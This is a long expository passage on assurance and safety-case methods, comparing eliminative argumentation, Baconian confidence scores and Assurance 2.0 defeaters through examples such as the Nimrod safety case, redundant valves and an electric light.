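The keypad map could include further doubts. For example, the reviewers may have followed accepted practice but had too little time, or accepted practice may itself be poor. Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can raise doubts forever, and that this disturbs most people when they first meet the method. They end a branch when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubts are credible. They add that any safety case may need revision when new information appears, and that its authors must always decide at some point that they have considered enough. A confidence map shows this decision, so a reviewer can question it.

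Considering only credible doubts answers the objection that nobody could ever finish a map. It does less to prevent bias, because the author decides which doubts are credible. Someone who already believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would have found very few doubts credible.

Even in the keypad map, the researchers give a reason for dismissing UC2 but none for dismissing UM1, UM2 or UC3. It is far from obvious that UC3 can be dismissed, because it is hard to know how many trials would cover every situation in which a marking could mislead someone. A reviewer could reopen UC3 from the map, but this would be harder with the GSN diagram, where UC3 does not appear.

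Practitioners still want better guidance on this point. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) interviewed people who work with assurance cases and listed stopping criteria among the requirements for a new way to assess confidence.

### What a passed test is worth

Goodenough and colleagues argue that a passed test adds confidence only if somebody can name the doubt it removes. They call a passed test "meaningless" by itself, although engineers usually treat one as good news.

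A small program with four blocks of code illustrates how eliminative argumentation rules out doubts. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious error", defined as an error that shows up every time the faulty code runs. The claim has four rebutting defeaters, each a doubt that a particular block is free of such errors. A test that successfully runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 removes three of these doubts. Repeating the test adds nothing, since an egregious error in any of those blocks would already have appeared. Only a test that runs block 3 can remove the fourth doubt.

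The evidence from the first test is open to doubt as well, because the engineers may have judged the result wrongly, tested an old version of the program, or been mistaken about which blocks ran. But nobody can undercut the rule "If every block has run successfully, no block contains an egregious error", because it follows from the definition. This is the kind of deductive step that Rushby wants throughout the upper part of a safety case. The next step up, from the blocks to the whole program, is less secure because the engineers may have missed a fifth block.

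A test that wasn't designed to address a particular doubt may still fail and reveal an unsuspected problem, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for testing in general. The researchers' point concerns tests that pass, and Bloomfield and Rushby use probability to reach a similar conclusion.

The Nimrod's 30 years of flying removed some doubts about whether the aircraft could fly safely as the air force had used it in the past. But by the early 2000s the air force was flying it more intensively, and the ageing aircraft had growing maintenance problems. "Unless its age or use has changed" would have been an obvious undercutting defeater. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had caused little alarm.

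### Hazards H1 and H2 as lists of doubts

The control system's evidence for H1 is a mathematical proof. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) shows how to map the doubts about such a proof. Its three doubts closely match Rushby's questions about formal verification, including whether the mathematical model fits the real system.

In one example, unauthorised people must not be able to start an engine. One reason to trust the model is that a tool produced it from the actual code. Another is that the engineers revised it from earlier models for which they could not prove this property. The failed attempts suggest that the proof is a real test, since some models do not pass it. But a suspicious reviewer could ask whether the engineers kept changing the model until the proof succeeded. The doubt "Unless the revisions made the model less accurate" would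 be a sensible addition to the map.

The map for H2 could start as follows. It uses the two valves from earlier in the comparison, and the status of each doubt is invented.

```
C1  H2 has a probability below one in a million per year
    R1  Unless separate faults in the two valves cause
        H2 more often than that
        E1  Fault tree analysis (one in four million)
            UM1  But the analysts used an old
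                 design                           [removed]
    IR1 If the fault tree gives this figure, it holds
        for the real valves
        UC1  Unless the failure rates assume water,
             and these valves carry acid          [open]
    R2  Unless a shared defect disables both valves
        more often than that                      [open]
    R3  Unless software faults cause H2 more often
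        than that
        E2  Development records (level 4)
    IR2 If the software meets level 4, it causes H2
        rarely enough
        UC2  Unless level 4 is too low for this
             hazard                               [open]
    IR3 If R1, R2 and R3 are false, C1 is true
        UC3  Unless H2 has some other cause       [open]
        UC4  Unless the causes together exceed the
             limit, though each is below it       [open]
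```

In the GSN tree, a single circle for the fault tree analysis stood below the claim about H2, and the argument looked finished. In eliminative argumentation, the same analysis removes at most one of the three rebutting doubts, and only after somebody has dealt with the acid.

R2 is the engineer's suspicion about the valves. If the chance of a shared defect is one in a hundred thousand per year, R2 is true and C1 is false, and no further argument can make the claim true. The engineers would have to switch to two different valve designs. They would then replace R2 with narrower doubts, such as that the same maintenance crew might fit both valves wrongly or that dirt in the fluid might block both.

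The author could also have written the suspicion as "unless the fault tree leaves out shared defects". This would be an undercutting defeater, because H2 might be rare enough even if the tree were incomplete. An engineer would examine the tree to remove this defeater, whereas removing R2 requires somebody to examine the valves.

UC4 comes from writing out IR3. Suppose separate faults cause H2 with a probability of 0.25 in a million per year, shared defects with 0.8 in a million, and software faults almost never. Each figure is below the limit of one in a million, but their total, 1.05 in a million, is above it.

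The map uses 14 nodes, compared with nine in CAE and five in GSN for the same branch. It covers only H2, so a fourth hazard would have to appear higher up, under the claim that the whole system is safe.

### Missing doubts and easy ones

UC3, "Unless H2 has some other cause", covers any cause the author has forgotten. Including it acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, but doesn't help anyone find what is missing. Ruling out UC3 is as hard as supporting the CAE side-claim that the fault tree is complete. Goodenough and colleagues expect authors to miss some defeaters, just as analysts miss some hazards, and recommend finding as many as is reasonable and practicable.

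In the Nimrod safety case, missing doubts were only part of the problem. According to Haddon-Cave, the fatal risk was among those the safety case had not properly dealt with. An entry reading "Unless fuel leaks onto the hot pipe [open]" might have prompted someone to ask about it before the safety case was accepted. But the manufacturers handed over the real document, and the customer signed it off, during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of its risks unresolved. The same people might also have accepted a map full of open doubts.

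An author can also fill the map with doubts that are easy to remove. The author might need only an afternoon to check whether the logs are accurate, the design is current and the reviewers were qualified. Ten such doubts, all marked as removed, would look thorough even if the author had left out the shared defect in the valves. Confirmation bias can affect the choice of doubts as much as the choice of evidence.

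One safeguard is to have somebody else propose doubts. Haddon-Cave cites Kelly's warning that a safety case needs both someone who can develop it and someone who can challenge its assumptions, and that the challenger is too often missing. A reviewer who had worked with acid valves would probably think of UC1 sooner than the analyst who took the failure rates from a catalogue.

Standard lists of doubts would help too. Goodenough points out that evidence of the same type shares the same weaknesses. Static analysis tools, for example, search a program's code for errors without running it. Whatever the program, the tool may be unable to detect some errors, the engineers may have used it incorrectly or on only part of the code, and the person checking its warnings may have dismissed a real error. Even a perfect analysis would not find timing errors, mistakes in the requirements or a confusing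 display. A company could require authors to answer each of these points whenever they cite static analysis, so that they could not leave out the awkward ones.

Neither safeguard works if the company does not want to hear the doubts. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, found that eliminative argumentation let its engineers doubt the structure of an argument as well as the evidence. It thought this made the assurance case "more honest", but noted that anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified may not welcome it.

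## Whether confidence can be measured by counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues eliminated four of the six most specific doubts about the keypad's markings and wrote the result as 4|6, which they call a Baconian probability and read as "four out of six". There are strong reasons to think such a score doesn't measure how much confidence a claim deserves, and the method's inventors pointed out some of them. If it did, an assessor could compare two safety cases, or set a pass mark, without going through hundreds of doubts one at a time.

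### How the score works

In i|n, n is the number of doubts people have identified and i is the number they have eliminated. A score of 0|n means that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts, not that the claim is false. A score of n|n means that no identified doubt remains, though people may identify more later.

The keypad map for hazard H2 contains eight defeaters, but only six count toward its score. The doubt about what a design review might find led to two narrower doubts, and the doubt about user errors led to four. Eliminating the narrower doubts also eliminates the broader one, so counting both would count the same doubt twice. The score therefore includes only the defeaters at or nearest the ends of the branches. The engineers have eliminated one of these six, so the score is 1|6.

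To score a higher claim, the author combines the doubts from every branch below it and adds any that apply only to that claim. If one branch scores 4|6, another scores 2|3, and the rule connecting them has one open doubt, the higher claim scores 6|10. A doubt that appears in both branches, such as whether the engineers tested the current version, counts only once.

Goodenough and colleagues do not simplify a score of 2|4 to 1|2 as if it were a fraction, because two doubts remain in the first case and one in the second. The score also differs from the probability that the claim is true. They illustrate this with the four-block program from their 2012 report, assuming that each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the probability that the whole program is free of such errors is 99.6%. A successful test of three blocks raises this to 99.9%,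 while the score rises from 0|4 to 3|4.

They find the score more insightful, which is true for an engineer deciding what to test next, but someone deciding whether to use the program would rather know the 99.9%. They suggest writing the required probability into a claim such as "the system is safe" and then counting the doubts about the revised claim.

### The same doubts with two scores

The program starts at block 1, continues through either block 2 or block 3, and ends at block 4, so it has two possible paths. The test ran blocks 1, 2 and 4. An engineer who lists one doubt per block scores this as 3|4, and an engineer who lists one doubt per path scores it as 1|2, although the program and the test are the same and the remaining problem in both cases is that nobody has run block 3. Goodenough and colleagues give this example themselves and warn against comparing scores from arguments with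 different structures.

A pass mark would therefore be arbitrary. A regulator who required engineers to eliminate three quarters of the doubts would accept one of these arguments and reject the other, even though both engineers were honest.

A dishonest author could add ten easily resolved doubts to the map for H2 and raise its score from 1|6 to 11|16, even though the same five doubts would still be open. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each defeater, warns about such "confidence-inflating" entries. It asks authors to record why they included or dismissed each doubt and how badly it could damage the argument.

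### Cohen's grades were ranks

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traced the score to its philosophical sources and found that its meaning had since changed. In 1620, Bacon told scientists to collect cases in which something such as heat occurs, similar cases in which it is absent, and cases in which it is present to different degrees. They should then reject every explanation that does not fit these cases. He never worked out how to grade the support for an explanation that survived.

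Cohen graded a hypothesis by counting the tests it had passed, and illustrated his system with von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard to see whether the bees would return to it. They might have recognised the source by its shape or smell, so he varied those too. In Cohen's system, each field has a list of such variables, starting with the ones most likely to expose a false hypothesis. Researchers use the list to define a series of tests, each of which varies everything the previous test varied plus one more variable. A hypothesis that has passed the first three of five tests has the grade 3|5.

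These grades can be compared because Cohen's tests are cumulative. A hypothesis at 3|5 has survived every challenge that one at 2|5 has, plus one more, so the evidence supports it better. But the comparison works only if both hypotheses faced the same series of tests. Different variables matter for the plumage of birds and the toxicity of drugs, so a 3|5 in one field cannot be compared with a 3|5 in the other.

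Even within one field, the grades rank support but don't measure how much better it is. Like finishing places in a race, where third may be a second or an hour behind second, they can't be meaningfully added. Repeating a test also doesn't improve the grade. If the third test succeeds a hundred times, the grade is still 3|5, though a failed repetition could reduce it to 2|5.

Counting defeaters ignores the conditions that made Cohen's comparisons valid. His 4|6 would mean that a hypothesis had passed the first four of six tests in a known series. In a confidence map, it can mean that any four of six doubts have been removed. A team would also score 4|6 if its only remaining doubts about the keypad were whether the reviewed design was current and whether the logs were accurate, even though both pieces of its evidence might then be worthless.

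### Schum's witness

Goodenough and colleagues relied partly on a summary of Cohen's work by David Schum, who had extended it from single inferences to chains of reasoning. In Schum's main example, a witness testifies that an event happened. A listener must first infer from the testimony that the witness believes it, then from that belief that the witness's senses recorded the event, and finally from that sensory evidence that the event happened. A lie would break the first step, wishful thinking the second, and poor eyesight the third.

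For each step, the listener can list questions about the witness and count how many have satisfactory answers. Schum adds up the unanswered ones along the chain. If two questions about honesty, one about objectivity and three about eyesight are unanswered, the conclusion depends on six unanswered questions. In an earlier version, he combined the answered questions from all three steps into a single expression.

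This apparent permission to add scores conflicts with Schum's repeated statements that Baconian grades only allow comparisons and that no algebra on them is meaningful. Graydon suggests resolving the contradiction by reading the sums only as an illustration of why a higher rank deserves more trust. On this reading, a listener can compare two witnesses step by step, using the same questions in the same order. If one witness does at least as well as the other at every step, that witness's testimony is at least as well supported. If one does better on honesty and the other on eyesight, the method does not rank them.

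### Doubts of unequal importance

Graydon uses a lopsided example to show what goes wrong when each doubt counts as one. The claim is that a program satisfies a safety requirement, and the evidence is a set of test results. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version. The other is that random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was writing it. Eliminating either doubt gives the same score, 1|2, but nobody would want to put the program into service with only the second doubt removed.

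In 2012 Goodenough and colleagues had already written that the numbers should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but they left this for later. According to Graydon, they then argued that weights were not essential because developers would not list trivial doubts, just as they do not list trivial hazards. Leaving out trivial doubts would exclude the memory errors, but two careful analysts could still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the engineers did with blocks and paths.

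Most doubts in real safety cases may be similar enough in importance for the count to be a useful approximation, but Graydon found no study that had tested this. He recommends renaming the measure to avoid confusion with Cohen's ranks, and wants anyone who writes about it to make clear that its validity is unproven.

Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues that takes the arithmetic further. It uses the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a curve that can represent uncertainty about a proportion. Duan and colleagues regard eliminating eight doubts out of ten as better than eliminating four out of five, because the analysts have found and dealt with more doubts. But two doubts remain in the first case and only one in the second, so a reader who cares most about unresolved doubts might prefer the second.

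### Splitting 4,603 tests

When a claim is about reliability, the score can be checked against a separate figure that statistics gives for the same evidence. Graydon reproduces an example from Goodenough and colleagues, which claims with 99% statistical confidence that a system's probability of failure is below 0.001 per demand (an occasion on which the system has to act).

If the true probability of failure were 0.001, the system would pass each test with probability 0.999 and would pass n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 99% confidence, this must be no more than 0.01:

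0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

The engineers therefore need 4,603 tests without a failure. A system that did not meet the target would pass them all by luck at most 1% of the time.

The confidence map divides this requirement into the doubt that a failure would appear in the first 4,100 tests and the doubt that one would appear in 503 additional tests. The table compares the scores for these two doubts with the statistical confidence after each possible amount of testing.

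| Tests passed without failure | Doubts eliminated | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 out of 2 | 0% |
| 503 only | 1 out of 2 | 39.5% |
| 4,100 only | 1 out of 2 | 98.3% |
| All 4,603 | 2 out of 2 | 99.0% |

The two middle rows have the same score. After 4,100 tests the team has nearly reached its target, but a system that just misses the target would pass 503 tests about 60% of the time. If the author had not split the requirement, a team with 4,602 successful tests would score 0|1, and one more success would raise the score to 1|1.

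Further tests do not change the score. After 9,206 tests without failure, statistical confidence would be 99.99%, but the score would still be 2|2. Goodenough and colleagues accept this. In a similar case, they note that once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt, 30,000 would add nothing. That is reasonable if the claim requires only 99% confidence. A team that wants credit for the extra tests can make a stronger claim.

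The percentages also have a weakness, because they are valid only if the tests resemble real use. If the control system's valves carried water in the tests but carry acid in service, all 4,603 tests could succeed without showing much about how the system handles acid. Cohen also held that a larger sample can increase statistical confidence in an estimate, but only tests under new conditions can raise the grade of support.

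Testing also becomes impractical for very rare failures. Showing with 99% confidence, by testing alone, that H2 has a probability below one in a million per year would take about 4.6 million years of operation without the hazard. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same difficulty for aircraft systems, where 1,000 copies would have to run continuously for well over a century. Regulators can still certify aircraft because engineers have other reasons to believe that a system contains few or no critical faults. If they are already 95% confident that it has none, testing only has to address the remaining 5% chance.

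### What is left without the number

Goodenough and colleagues have an answer to much of this criticism. They write that the denominator is "not so interesting" and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. For the four-block program, one doubt remains under either score. The ten easy doubts in the map for H2 would not shorten the list of open doubts.

The number of remaining doubts also depends on how finely they are divided. Someone drawing the keypad map could split "Unless the users were atypical" into separate doubts about age, eyesight and training. The map would then have four open doubts instead of two, with the same keypad and the same evidence. In the reliability example, the count is one whether the team still has to run 503 tests or 4,100. A reader needs to know what the doubts are, and the total adds very little.

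Even without the score, eliminative argumentation makes authors look for doubts and record the ones that remain, which is most of its value. BlackBerry QNX calls its own version "still not quantitative". Graydon objects to the arithmetic, not to the search for doubts. He finds that an earlier method he co-authored is consistent with Bacon's idea. That method has no score but requires authors to argue that they have identified the gaps in their knowledge and that the remaining gaps are acceptable.

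The method loses a quick way to summarise a large map. An assessor with 200 open doubts and two weeks to review them needs to know where to start. The severity ratings in *Defeater Cards* would help more than a score of 600|800, provided someone other than the author checks them.

Authors can also put numbers inside the claims when they have a suitable model. Goodenough and Weinstock do this with a physical triangle whose two shorter sides measure 3 and 4. Pythagoras' theorem gives 5 for the third side, but real sides and angles are never exact. They allow an error of 0.02 in each short side and one degree in the right angle, all with 99% confidence. The third side is then within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66% confidence. Their claim required 0.02 with 99% confidence, so the evidence isn't good enough. Most of the error comes from the angle, so the engineers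 should measure it more precisely, which they could not have learned by counting doubts.

### Adding up probabilities

In Assurance 2.0, the number attached to each doubt is a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby define the doubt in a claim as one minus the confidence in it, and one of their two formulas is a "sum of doubts". Imagine that the engineers are 95% confident in each of their claims about H1, H2 and H3, and 98% confident in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete:

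doubt in the parent claim ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17

confidence in the parent claim ≥ 1 − 0.17 = 0.83

The formula works because the step is deductive, so the parent claim can be false only if at least one of the four claims below it is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the four claims' probabilities of being false, even if the same mistake could make several of them false at once.

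The other formula multiplies the four confidences and gives 0.84, but it treats the claims as independent. In a system that keeps tasks apart in both time and memory, for example, one faulty operating system kernel could break both of these seemingly separate properties. Bloomfield and Rushby, who give this example, expect reasonable estimates to lie between the two formulas' results.

Giving each doubt a probability treats Graydon's pair of doubts better than counting does, because the analyst can give the memory errors a probability close to zero. Splitting a doubt also leaves confidence unchanged if the analyst splits its probability too. But an analyst who replaces one doubt of 0.05 with five doubts of 0.05 each reduces confidence by 20 percentage points without learning anything new.

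Another problem is that small doubts accumulate in large arguments. Four items with a confidence of 0.99 each give their parent claim 0.96. If each of those items rests on four others, and so on for four levels, the argument has 256 pieces of evidence at 0.99. Multiplying these confidences gives the top claim 0.07, and adding up the doubts gives it zero. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures may have little direct value, and that assessors may disagree widely about the starting probabilities. They calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged logically sound, and use them to find weak branches and compare versions of a case.

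*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which follows Assurance 2.0, treats every claim above an unresolved doubt as unsupported, and any probability attached to those claims as meaningless, until someone has refuted the doubt or accepted it as residual. Under this rule, a team could not use a high probability elsewhere in the argument to compensate for an open doubt about H2.

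### Implausible results from twelve methods

Researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

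The two researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published example, to check that they understood the method, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. They then looked for a similar argument for which the method would give an implausible answer, and found at least one for nine methods. Only two of the proposals included any empirical assessment. The others mostly offered an example in which the answer looked sensible.

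Averaging confidence scores can mislead. One of the methods calculates confidence that a computation is correct partly by averaging confidence in the specification with confidence in the proof that the software meets it. If the specification were worthless and the proof perfect, an equally weighted average would be halfway between no confidence and full confidence, even though meeting a worthless specification is no reason to trust the software.

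Counterexamples do not show that these methods are worse than unaided judgement, which can also be wrong. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Their review did not cover Baconian scores as such and appeared before the work on the sum of doubts, but both measures need the same kind of test.

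### Grades in words

Goodenough and Weinstock later worked on a version of eliminative argumentation that does not count doubts. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, grade confidence that a doubt has been resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high. The person writing the argument also writes inference rules that assign a grade to each combination of evidence, and should justify those rules.

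The simplest example is a doubt about whether a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has none. Adding a formal proof would give high confidence, but the proof is not available yet. The map therefore shows both the current grade and what the team must do to raise it, which is why the approach is called incremental assurance.

These grades are closer to Cohen's ranks than counting was. The higher grade deserves more confidence because it requires all the evidence for the lower one and something more, and nobody has to treat the difference between moderate and high as a fixed amount. As with Cohen's ranks, "moderate" may mean something quite different for a sorting routine than for a valve.

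Diemert and colleagues also applied the method to part of an argument for a Canadian air traffic control system. Two aircraft in the same airspace may occasionally use the same identification code, which could cause a controller's screen to show one aircraft's altitude for the other. The evidence that the software detects duplicates in time includes simulations scripted from real operations. No available analysis showed that the scripts covered the identified hazardous scenarios, so confidence in their coverage was low. Under the method's rules, that weakness carries up the argument, and the team cannot claim high confidence that it has dealt with duplicates from incoming aircraft, whereas a count would have treated the weakness as one open doubt among several.

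The method leaves the hardest judgement to the author, who must decide how much doubt can remain about a piece of evidence before it no longer qualifies for its grade. Diemert and colleagues were still working on a formal way to combine different degrees of confidence.

In his 2026 dissertation, Diemert offers an answer called Certus, a small language in which assessors express their belief in phrases such as "very high" and write rules for how belief moves through an argument. Certus represents these phrases as fuzzy sets, which have gradual boundaries, so a strength of belief can count partly as "high" and partly as "very high". According to *Certus* (2025), confidence in a doubt also comes in degrees. An assessor can have low confidence in a doubt that is not very credible but cannot be ruled out, such as Graydon's corrupted test report, and very high confidence in one that is probably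 true.

Because authors write their own rules, they could accidentally write one that makes a claim more believable when someone raises a doubt about it. The software therefore checks every rule against 12 requirements for handling defeaters before it calculates anything. Diemert tested how Certus behaves in large arguments and how sensitive its results are to changes in the inputs, and applied it in a case study. These tests can show that the calculations are stable and usable. To learn whether claims that Certus rates "very high" are true more often than claims it rates "moderate", researchers would have to compare its ratings with what later happened to real systems.

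## Adding doubts to a positive argument

A safety argument can combine a tree of claims with a list of doubts. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) keep the positive CAE argument and let people attach doubts to it. They also show how to write a whole eliminative argument in CAE, which makes it easier to ask whether the two forms prove the same thing.

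### Exploratory and exact defeaters

An exploratory defeater can be used to raise a doubt about any node, whether a claim, an argument step, a piece of evidence or another defeater. It does not have to contradict the node. In the control-system tree, an engineer could add one to the side-claim about the list of hazards and write only "I think there is something missing here". To investigate the doubt, somebody builds a small argument, called a subcase, under the defeater.

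If the subcase shows that the worry was unfounded, the defeater is refuted and the original argument stands. If the worry was justified, the defeater is sustained, and the team has to revise the argument and perhaps the system. The team may also accept the defeater as a residual risk, though Bloomfield and Rushby would allow this only if such risks are small both individually and in total. For example, people can make mistakes when they check a code analysis program's warnings by hand, so ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

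The team can leave old defeaters in the diagram as comments, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. The drawing program can hide these comments from assessors who want to judge the finished argument by itself.

An exact defeater states the negation of a claim and is a step in the argument itself. The claim has no other support, so the author has to show that the negation is false. To argue eliminatively, the author keeps "The system is safe" at the top, attaches the exact defeater "The system is unsafe", and lists below it the reasons the system might be unsafe. Software cannot easily tell whether one English sentence negates another, so the author has to mark the defeater as exact.

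### True, false and unsupported

Every claim has one of three statuses, which depends on what is below it and on any defeaters that point to it.

| Node | Status |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing below it | Unsupported |
| Assumption | True |
| Claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly supports it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
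| Claim above an "and" step | True if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim above an "or" step | True if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an exploratory defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's status, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
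| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |

In the last row, "false" means only that the team has accepted the risk and decided to go ahead. The team has not disproved the doubt, which may well be true.

An uninvestigated doubt, or defeater, makes a claim unsupported, just as a sustained one does. The claims above it, up to the top one, then become unsupported too, so one sentence from a reviewer is enough to keep the case from being complete. The team checks the defeater's status to decide what to do next. If the defeater is true, the argument needs repair, and if it is unsupported, somebody still has to investigate it. This strictness could be awkward once a system is in service and people discover new threats, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking defeaters to let the team deal with the most significant ones first.

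The software assumes that a step is sound unless someone has raised a defeater against it. Bloomfield and colleagues preferred defeaters to having reviewers tick each step they had checked, because a defeater records what is wrong. The disadvantage is that an unexamined step looks the same as one that a reviewer has examined and found sound.

### Why a false subclaim does not make its parent false

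Suppose new evidence shows that hazard H1 can still occur, though only about once in a million years. The claim "H1 can no longer occur" is then false, but the system may still be acceptably safe, because that rate may be within the limit for H1.

An argument step has the form A → B, where A is the side-claim and subclaims together and B is the parent claim. If A is true, B must be true, but if A is false, B may still be true. Concluding that B is false because A is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, as in "All dogs are animals, and this is not a dog, so it is not an animal". When A is false, the parent claim is therefore unsupported, but there is no reason yet to think that it is false.

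If a parent claim is true exactly when all its subclaims are, a false subclaim makes it false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this exception, but their software does not apply it because the software does not interpret the sentences in the boxes. When they published the rules in 2024, the software could not yet reason with false claims.

### The electric light

The diagram below simplifies Bloomfield and colleagues' example, in which an electrician has installed a new light and somebody wants assurance that it works. C marks a claim, W a side-claim, D an exploratory defeater, X an exact defeater and E evidence.

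```
C1  The light is OK
    "And" step
        W1  Only the bulb, switch and wiring matter
            D1  These three cases are not enough
                "Or" step
                    C5  The bulb is OK now but soon wears out
                        X1  The bulb has a long life
                            "Or" step
                                C8  It is an LED
                                    E1  Evidence of bulb type
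                                C9  Its label promises
                                    10,000 hours
                    C6  The switch is OK now but soon fails
                    C7  The wiring is OK now but soon fails
        C2  The bulb is OK
        C3  The switch is OK
        C4  The wiring is OK
```

Suppose that C2, C3 and C4 are true and that W1 has good support, which the diagram leaves out. Without D1, the top claim would be true. D1 is the objection that the argument covers only the present, and that any of the three parts might soon fail.

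The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so C8 is true. An "or" step needs only one true subclaim, which makes X1 true. X1 is an exact defeater, so C5 is false. C6 and C7 are unsupported because they have nothing below them. The "or" step above them therefore has no true subclaim, and D1 is unsupported too. Because D1 is an open defeater, W1 is unsupported, and so is C1, even though the light works today.

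The objection shows that "OK" was vague. It meant "OK now", but a customer would also expect the light to last. Bloomfield and colleagues would revise the top claim to cover a stated period and pattern of use, and give the argument separate branches for the present and the future. They made the example elaborate to illustrate the rules. In practice, they would assume that a light can fail in the near future, which makes D1 true and immediately shows that the argument needs revision.

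An exact negation is hard to write, even in this small example. If the bulb is already broken, it does not have a long life, but it is not "OK now" either, so X1 and C5 are both false. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the author should explain why the two claims are opposites, and may have to reword them.

If the electrician also shows that the switch and wiring will last, then C5, C6 and C7 are all false. Under the rules, D1 is still unsupported rather than refuted, because there could be a fourth reason why the three cases are not enough, such as rain getting into the fitting. To refute D1, the author also has to argue that there are no other reasons.

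### Whether "not unsafe" means "safe"

An eliminative argument establishes that a system is "not unsafe" by refuting every way it could be unsafe. In classical logic, which most mathematicians use, "not unsafe" is equivalent to "safe". Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "not unsafe" to "safe", because a proof that the system is safe must show directly why it is safe.

The harder part is refuting ¬S in the first place. Let R₁ to Rₙ be the reasons on the author's list, with ∨ for "or". Two statements connect them to safety:

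(R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ) → ¬S

¬S → (R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ)

The upper statement means that any reason on the list would make the system unsafe. It is useful for showing that a system is unsafe, but refuting all the reasons and then concluding that the system is safe would again deny the antecedent. For that conclusion the author needs the lower statement, which means that an unsafe system must be unsafe for one of the listed reasons. Classical logic allows us to swap its two sides if we negate both:

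¬(R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ) → S

By De Morgan's law, "not (P or Q)" is the same as "not P and not Q", so this becomes:

(¬R₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ) → S

This is an ordinary positive argument, in which ¬R₁ might be "Hazard H1 is under control". The two forms therefore rest on the same premise, and in classical logic the answer is yes, provided the list is complete.

In Assurance 2.0, the author has to support a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, such as "There are no other hazards". In eliminative argumentation, the author has to remove an undercutting defeater, such as "Unless not all hazards have been identified". The same evidence would serve both purposes and leave the same uncertainty.

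Eliminative argumentation lets an author mark an inference rule "Is OK", meaning that nothing can undercut it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that this label is for tautologies, where the premise is deductively equivalent to the conclusion. An author could fairly use it for the rule about the four blocks of code, which follows from a definition, but using it for a list of hazards would hide the most important doubt.

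### Two redundant parts

Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss a system with two redundant parts, A and B, where either one is enough to keep it safe. Anyone arguing that the system is safe has to show that it is safe when only A works, when only B works, and when both work, since the parts might interfere with each other. These claims are joined by "and". Claiming that the system is safe because A works or B works would be too weak, because the "or" would allow an argument about A alone, and nobody knows in advance which part will be working. In the negative version, De Morgan's law turns the "and" into an "or", because a problem in any one of the three situations would make the system unsafe.

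The symbolic versions are equivalent, but the negative version they give in English differs slightly. Their reasons are that A is not working safely, that B is not, or that neither is. Taken literally, a failure of A would not make the system unsafe, because B would take over. "Neither" also covers the case where both parts have failed, which their positive list omits.

The missing situation could be the one that matters most. In the control system, a shared defect that disables both valves would cause H2. People may think of such a failure sooner if they ask how a system could be unsafe than if they ask when it is safe, but a single example is very weak evidence for that.

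### Which form to start from

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to show that a system is safe rather than that it is not unsafe. They think the designers must have built in the reasons why a system is safe, and the argument should explain those reasons. This preference resembles intuitionistic logic, which they considered requiring. They decided against it, partly because most safety arguments have a step that covers a list of hazards. Nobody can know that such a list is complete, so the step means "we know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe", which is closer to "not unsafe" than to "safe".

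They also regard defeaters as temporary and think a finished case should have no open ones except accepted residual risks. Their colleague Shankar says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Goodenough and colleagues start from doubts because they think evidence adds confidence only by removing a doubt. In their view, the person approving the system needs to know which doubts remain.

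An engineer who has to modify the system probably learns more from the positive argument, because it shows which features keep the system safe. Someone deciding whether to trust the system also needs the doubts. Assurance 2.0 can provide both, but if nobody raises defeaters, the software treats every step as sound and the case looks finished. An eliminative argument without any doubts, by contrast, would be almost empty.

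Assurance 2.0 therefore depends on people looking for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby called for a systematic search when they introduced the method. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends searching using counterclaims and whole counter-cases. An exact defeater helps with this, because a team unpersuaded by somebody else's argument can try to build the opposite one.

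### Challenges and confidence arguments in GSN

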